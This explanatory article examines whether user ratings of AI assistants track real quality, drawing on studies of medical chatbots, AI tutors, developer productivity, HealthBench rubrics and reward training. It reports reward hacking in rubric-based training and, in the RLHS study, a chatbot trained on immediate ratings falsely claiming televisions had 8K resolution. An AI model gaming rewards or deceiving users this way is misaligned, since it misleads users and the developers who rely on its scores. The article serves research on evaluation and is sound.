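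Satisfaction and accuracy were both high in this trial, but it can't show that satisfaction tracked accuracy. A doctor watched every conversation and corrected any mistakes with the patient before the patient filled in the satisfaction survey, so some of the satisfaction may have been with the doctor. Patients never saw AMIE's treatment plans, so they could not have noticed the weaknesses clinicians found in them. The clinic's staff also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnosis they recorded. The trial had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether patients got better faster with AMIE.

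### What a like rate leaves out

Companies often report the share of ratings that are positive. Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, tested ten chatbots for German patients with rheumatic diseases such as arthritis. The chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o and drew on official treatment guidelines, gave 6,291 answers over five months. Users rated 42.5% of the answers, an unusually large share, and 92.9% of those ratings were positive.

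The 92.9% applies only to the rated answers. The 2,481 likes amount to 39% of all answers, so the true share of liked answers could be anywhere from 39%, if users disliked every answer they left unrated, to 97%, if they liked every one. The share is surely closer to the top of this range, but the likes alone aren't enough to confirm that. People who had longer conversations rated more of the answers, and people who found the chatbot useless may have left without rating anything.

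The like rate is also a poor guide to accuracy. A language model tuned on two rheumatologists' ratings graded every answer. It judged 79.1% fully correct, 14.9% partly correct and 6.0% incorrect, meaning they had major errors that could do harm. If errors were as common among the rated answers as among the rest, users rated about 160 incorrect answers. Of the 190 dislikes users gave, 125 were for insufficient answers, which leaves 65 for all other reasons, including factual mistakes. So users must have either liked most of the incorrect answers or disliked them only for saying too little.

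This calculation relies on the language model's grades, which matched the rheumatologists' fairly well on correctness but may still be wrong about many individual answers. Wilhelmi and colleagues collected data on both correctness and user ratings, but do not report whether users liked correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Some patients could spot a mistake. The chatbot for one spinal disease relied on an outdated guideline and said that no drugs of a certain type were approved for the disease. A user commented that two such drugs, Rinvoq and Xeljanz, were approved.

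The result also depends on the question. In an optional survey of 602 users, 80.2% thought the chatbot was a useful addition to existing leaflets and websites, 67.3% found its answers trustworthy and 56.0% preferred it to an internet search. Someone can tap "like" on an answer without trusting it enough to act on it. The study did not track the patients' health, and Wilhelmi and colleagues say later research should check whether the chatbots improve patients' knowledge or help them keep to their treatment.

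### Students' ratings and later grades

For decades, universities have used students' ratings to judge teachers. In 2010 the economists Scott Carrell and James West published *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, a study of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to teachers at random for its core courses, and everyone in a course takes the same exams. Students must also take follow-on courses, so the researchers could see how well each teacher had prepared them.

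Teachers whose students did well in the first course got higher ratings from them, while those whose students did well in later courses got lower ratings. The ratings therefore tracked the outcome students could see when they filled in the form. In calculus, less experienced teachers tended to raise grades in the first course, while more experienced ones did more for later performance. A likely explanation is that some teachers prepare students closely for the coming exam, while others give them a deeper understanding, which is harder work and only helps later.

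Other studies compare many classes on the same course to see whether those that rate their teachers highly also do well in a shared exam. An influential review from 1981 found a correlation of 0.43. In 2017 Bob Uttl and colleagues reanalysed this research in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*. They found that the high figure came largely from small studies, and that small studies with disappointing results had probably gone unpublished. Large studies found little or no correlation, as did the 2017 paper's updated analysis of all the evidence.

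Uttl and colleagues' result differs slightly from Carrell and West's, which did show a positive link within the same course. Both studies count against using ratings to decide who teaches best, but they don't show that ratings are useless for other purposes. A student can reliably report that a teacher is inaudible or never turns up, but few courses have teachers that bad, so such reports contribute little to the overall correlation.

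### AI tutors

AI tutors raise the same question, because an assistant that supplies answers makes homework easier but can leave a student with less practice. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. During mathematics practice, one group used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another used a version instructed to give hints instead of answers, and a third had only their books and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

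| Group, compared with books and notes | Practice score | Exam score | Students' own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower | No sense of having learned less |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference | A sense of having done better in the exam |

Both groups overestimated how much the chatbot had helped them. Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer, and they could not tell from their practice scores that they were learning less. The hints removed this harm, but students who received them were still overconfident. A company that trained a tutor on students' satisfaction, or even on their practice scores, would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

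Students' satisfaction with a tutor can also match how much they learn. Gregory Kestin and colleagues describe a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Each student studied one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a class with group exercises, and took a test after each. The tutor had instructions to go one step at a time and correct solutions to work from. The typical gain in test scores was more than twice as large with the tutor, although students usually spent less time on the lesson. They also felt more engaged and motivated. The tests came straight after the lessons, so they didn't measure how much students remembered by the end of the year.

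The two trials used different tutors, subjects and students, so they can't show whether AI tutors work in general. Bastani and colleagues' trial is more useful for judging satisfaction because it measured practice, exam results and impressions in the same students.

### Feeling faster at work

At work, the usual measure of a tool's success is whether people say it saves them time. Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, asked 29 Portuguese doctors and medical students to use an AI assistant for five working days. Participants rated its time saving at 4.27 out of 5 and its help with decisions at 4.16. The assistant's maker ran the study, which had no comparison group. Nobody timed the doctors' work or checked their decisions. The number of people submitting daily ratings fell from 27 on the first day to 12 on the last, and those who stopped may have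 been less impressed.

An experiment with programmers shows why timing matters. In July 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

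Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards they thought AI had cut the time they needed by 20%. Before starting, they had expected it to cut the time by 24%.

These experts cared about the projects and could see whether their code worked. But they had to estimate how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they could not observe. Using AI may also have been less tiring. That is a good reason to like it, but they could easily have mistaken the reduced effort for speed.

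METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down is out of date. METR began a second study in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. It estimated that programmers from the first study were 18% faster with AI and that new recruits were 4% faster, though neither figure was statistically significant. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Programmers who feel faster with today's tools may well be right, though programmers in the first study also felt faster while AI was slowing them down.

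The second study also shows that a tool's popularity can make its effects hard to measure, because users may be unwilling to give it up even for a few tasks.

### When satisfaction tracks outcomes

Satisfaction seems most likely to match the outcome when people see the result soon, can judge it, and bear the consequences if it is bad. This is an untested interpretation of the evidence, because none of these studies deliberately varied the three conditions.

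Timing best explains the Air Force results. Students rated their teachers after seeing how the first course had gone but before taking the next one, and their ratings matched their results only in the first. The Turkish students gave their opinions before they knew their exam marks. They might have rated the chatbot lower a week after getting their marks back.

People can see a result and still misjudge it if they can't tell what caused it or what would have happened otherwise. The programmers in METR's study finished each task and still believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Patients are often in a worse position, since most minor illnesses get better whatever anyone advises. Someone who takes a useless remedy for a cold and recovers within a week may wrongly credit the remedy.

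People may also be satisfied with something because others pay for it. Most of the patients in Fenton and colleagues' study had insurance, so they did not pay the full price of an extra scan or prescription. METR paid its programmers by the hour, which gave them less reason than usual to notice when their work went slowly. This condition has the weakest evidence of the three, because no study here compared people who paid with people who didn't.

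The hospital scores are an important exception. Emergency patients could not judge most of their treatment or know who would be alive a year later, yet hospitals with happier patients had fewer deaths. Patients could see whether staff listened and explained things, and hospitals that do this well seem to do other things well too. So satisfaction can be informative even when people can't see the outcome, as long as what they do see is correlated with it. But training on approval can break this correlation, because an assistant can learn to seem attentive without getting better at medicine.

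Users' ratings probably deserve more trust when users can soon tell whether an answer was good. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula and tries it knows within seconds whether it works. The same person can't easily judge whether a program has a security flaw that an attacker might find next year, and the results of pension advice may not be clear for decades. If an assistant recommends twice the right dose of medicine for a feverish toddler, a parent who follows the advice will probably see the temperature fall, and may then be even more pleased with the answer.

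## Ways to make ratings track quality better

Ratings track quality poorly when raters judge everything about an answer at once, miss its mistakes, judge it too early or share a bias. Researchers have tested fixes for each problem. Most help, but several create a new proxy for quality that an assistant can learn to exploit.

### Checklists instead of overall impressions

An overall rating mixes accuracy, completeness and tone. A rubric separates them into specific criteria that an answer either meets or does not. The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in May 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer gains 7 points for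 stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, *Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026).

The score is

total points of the criteria met / total positive points available,

and a negative result counts as zero.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) show how this worked for an answer from DR. INFO, their company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop and falling blood pressure, even though staff have given clotting factor.

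| Criterion | Worth | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the clinician to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends more clotting factor, with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, so the answer scores 0. If the answer had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, the total would have been 17 and the score 0.68. The developer can also see from the rubric what was missing, which a rater's click doesn't show.

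Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy but only 21.6% of the points for completeness. Where a rubric warned against a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made that claim. A single satisfaction score would not have shown these separate results.

### Whose judgement a rubric contains

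Paying physicians to check every criterion would be slow and expensive, so HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as its grader. Agnoli and colleagues compared the grader with physicians on 3,000 judgements using macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria an answer meets and the ones it doesn't. A perfect score is 1, and marking every criterion as met would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against one another. Physicians don't agree with one another all that well, but GPT-4.1 is about as good a stand-in for a physician as another physician would be.

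Breaking a judgement into yes-or-no questions clearly doesn't make it objective. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 physician judgements on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance, and the implied kappa, which corrects for this, is just under 0.4. The raters who chose between summaries for OpenAI in 2020 had a kappa of 0.44, though the tasks are very different.

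Fuller descriptions of each case would reduce disagreement among physicians, but only a little. Missing context and ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 but explained only about 3% of the variation. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A few unusually strict or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, and who the physician was explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

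Choosing the criteria and their points also takes judgement, such as deciding that calling for help is worth 10 points and mentioning fluids 7. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench sets such priorities without a transparent rationale, and proposes generating criteria from official treatment guidelines. This makes a criterion's source easier to trace, but guidelines also depend on the judgement of expert panels, and they can't determine how warm an answer should be. If one of the three psychiatrists who disagreed about reminding users that they are talking to an AI had written the rubric, the scores would not have shown that the disagreement existed, even though it was unresolved.

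HealthBench's successors change its format in different ways. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, which has 525 requests from clinicians and adjusts its scores for length. ClinConsensus has 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of them. *ExecRubrics* (2026) lists similar tests for other professions and warns that graders may interpret vague criteria inconsistently or fall back on the overall impression that the rubric was supposed to replace.

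### Errors that nobody listed

A rubric can only penalise mistakes that its criteria cover. To test how much this matters, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the original rubric. The 13 kinds of error included wrong doses, invented evidence and missed emergencies.

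The original and altered versions most often got the same score. On HealthBench, the original had a 0.60 probability of outscoring the altered version, counting a tie as half, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The figure for HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, probably in part because it has about two criteria per question, compared with HealthBench's 11. In one case, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high scored the same as the safe answer.

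Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of these errors, and in about 80% of their verdicts they said the error could change a diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses, which were among the errors that rubrics caught least often. For the parent with the feverish toddler, a rubric would reliably catch the doubled dose only if it stated the right volume for the stronger medicine. A vaguer criterion, such as "gives a safe dose", would leave the grader to work out the figure.

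Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each kind of error. The grader then caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of wrong treatments. But the criteria specified exactly what to look for, and the grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

### Training on rubric scores

A rubric score can also serve as a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each criterion a weight and calculated

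reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

In another version, which worked slightly better, a judge model read the whole rubric and gave each answer one mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge model saw besides the answer | HealthBench score after training |
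|---|---|
| Only the question | 23.9% |
| A good reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer and the rubric each raised the score by about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. Rubrics written by a model worked as well as the physicians' rubrics, which makes the method much cheaper. But the test rewards meeting a rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the model may have partly learned what that judge accepts. A separate experiment in science is more reassuring because it used a multiple-choice test, where the right answer doesn't depend on a judge. Training with rubrics raised scores on that test by up to 7% relative to training on plain marks.

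Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for over-optimisation directly. They trained a similar model on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the grader's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, early in training all three rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, and later they rejected 65%. The grader accepted answers that met half of a two-part requirement, or that hinted at a point without making it. With a better grader, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

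The rubrics were incomplete, so the better grader did not solve the problem. When the three strong models judged medical answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered accuracy by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

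About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding something. The model therefore learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones, even though rubrics were meant to remove the preference for length. HealthBench also favors including things, but less strongly, with 76% of the weight. The size of the effect is uncertain because no people compared the two models' answers overall, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once.

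### Helping raters find mistakes

Another approach is to keep human raters but help them find flaws. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) extended this to code with a model called CriticGPT. People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid reviewers 63% of the time on mistakes that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked as flawless.

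Giving raters critiques written by a model such as OpenAI's CriticGPT addresses the problem Wen and colleagues found, that raters approved convincing wrong answers. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and a rater who believes such a report may mark down a correct answer. When people worked with CriticGPT, they caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF too, so it could learn to sound perceptive without being right, as an assistant can.

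Farrow and colleagues tested a different kind of help, a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each. They used it on 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored equally. It picked out the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors the rubric had missed. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these flags may have been right. Still, raters who see a warning on more than half of ordinary answers will probably start to ignore the warnings.

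### Asking after the outcome

Better-informed raters still can't judge consequences that haven't happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried collecting ratings after the consequences were known.

Liang and colleagues' main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. A customer who wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot about three models. Only the chatbot can see the televisions' features. The customer then buys one or leaves. Liang and colleagues define the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, utility is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying twice as much as necessary gives 0.5.

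Researchers trained chatbots on ratings from customers played by a language model. One chatbot learned from ratings that the customers gave as soon as they had decided. Another learned from ratings they gave after finding out whether the purchase met their requirement, a method the researchers call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

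Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. These immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the honest chatbot, which was trained with hindsight, but not for the other one. Whether immediate ratings track quality therefore depends partly on how the company trained the assistant.

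The experiment is a favourable case, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the customer finds out immediately. Nobody can show a rater how pension advice will turn out, so a company would have to simulate the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation removes the incentive to deceive. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so raising false hopes doesn't improve its rating. That is an advantage, but if the simulating model is wrong about pensions, it will reward advice based on the same error.

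Sometimes even the real outcome misleads, as when a child's fever falls after a double dose.

### Correcting the ratings afterwards

Companies can also correct ratings for known biases, as voting sites do for length and layout. These corrections take little effort and needn't make a reward model less accurate, but they only work for features that someone has thought to measure.

Careless raters need a different correction. One option is to add a reliability β for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

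P(the rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

If A's score is higher by 1, a rater with β = 2 chooses it 88% of the time, while a rater with β = 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. Fitting β along with the scores gives less weight to erratic raters without discarding their ratings. But β measures agreement with the common ranking, so a careful rater with unusual tastes would look careless, which is also a problem with Cai and Li's filter for inattentive users.

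Ghafouri and colleagues argue that no single correction of this kind is enough, because ratings can be unreliable for different reasons. They suggest dropping or down-weighting ratings from people who have no opinion, rewriting questions that people interpret differently, and keeping stable disagreement. Companies can't identify inconsistent raters by screening for demographics, ideology or personality, since none of these predicted inconsistency in the study's data. No one has yet tested whether sorting ratings this way improves a reward model.

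When experts disagree on principle, Jafari and colleagues recommend learning from their separate judgements instead of averaging them, because an average of several coherent clinical approaches may match none of them. A developer could train one reward model per approach and check which answers all the models score as acceptable. Where the approaches conflict, the assistant still has to answer the user, so the developer must choose an approach or let the user choose.

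### Combining several signals

No single signal covers every aspect of quality, so developers use several. Programs can check mathematics and code, rubrics can cover known facts, and ratings can cover tone and clarity. The way a developer combines these signals can matter as much as the quality of each one.

Suppose the total reward is 70% rubric score and 30% approval, and the rubric for the toddler's fever has ten equal criteria. The warm reply with the doubled dose meets nine of them and gets an approval score of 0.9. A curt reply with the right dose meets all ten and gets 0.5. The totals are

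The warm reply scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.90, and the curt one scores 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

Training would favour the answer that recommends an overdose. If a wrong dose instead reduced the whole reward to zero, charm could not make up for it. But such a veto needs a very reliable check. Farrow and colleagues' fact-checker would have vetoed more than half of the ordinary answers.

It is harder to decide where to use user reactions. Training on heart reactions, even at a low weight, made Meta's general assistant say goodbye too often. Companies can instead use reactions to rank candidate answers or for evaluation. OpenAI no longer lets user reactions outweigh behavioural problems in its evaluations.

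In *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), Kongsilp studied when user reactions are worth training on. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge accepted as successes. Its test score started at about 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score rose to 55 in a week but fell to 27 by the end of the second week.

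Kongsilp then had a separate model judge each attempt from the simulated user's reaction. An early version counted politeness as approval. When one shopper said "thank you so much for trying" and left without buying anything, it recorded a complete success. Three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and attempts without one were not used for training. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the runs that used true outcomes, but by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, but Kongsilp could not tell whether that caused the decline.

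In a second test, the model worked in customer service, changing bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customers couldn't see. The judge recognized the customers' thanks correctly, but the task had failed in 80% of the conversations it accepted. After training on thanks, a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training only on verified successes also lowered its completion rate, to 13%, so bad feedback explains only part of the fall. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where the model trained on verified successes completed 35% and the one trained on thanks completed 2%.

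Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. All the users were simulated and the models were tiny by commercial standards, so the speed of the collapse may not carry over to a large assistant. The first rule should hold for models of any size, because even honest customers can't reliably report whether their flight was cancelled if they have no way to check.

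Kongsilp also proposes learning from what people do later, such as returning an item, cancelling a booking or asking for the same thing again. These actions are less likely than ratings to be influenced by politeness. But they happen late, people also return things for reasons unrelated to the assistant's quality, and the idea hasn't been tested over long periods of training.
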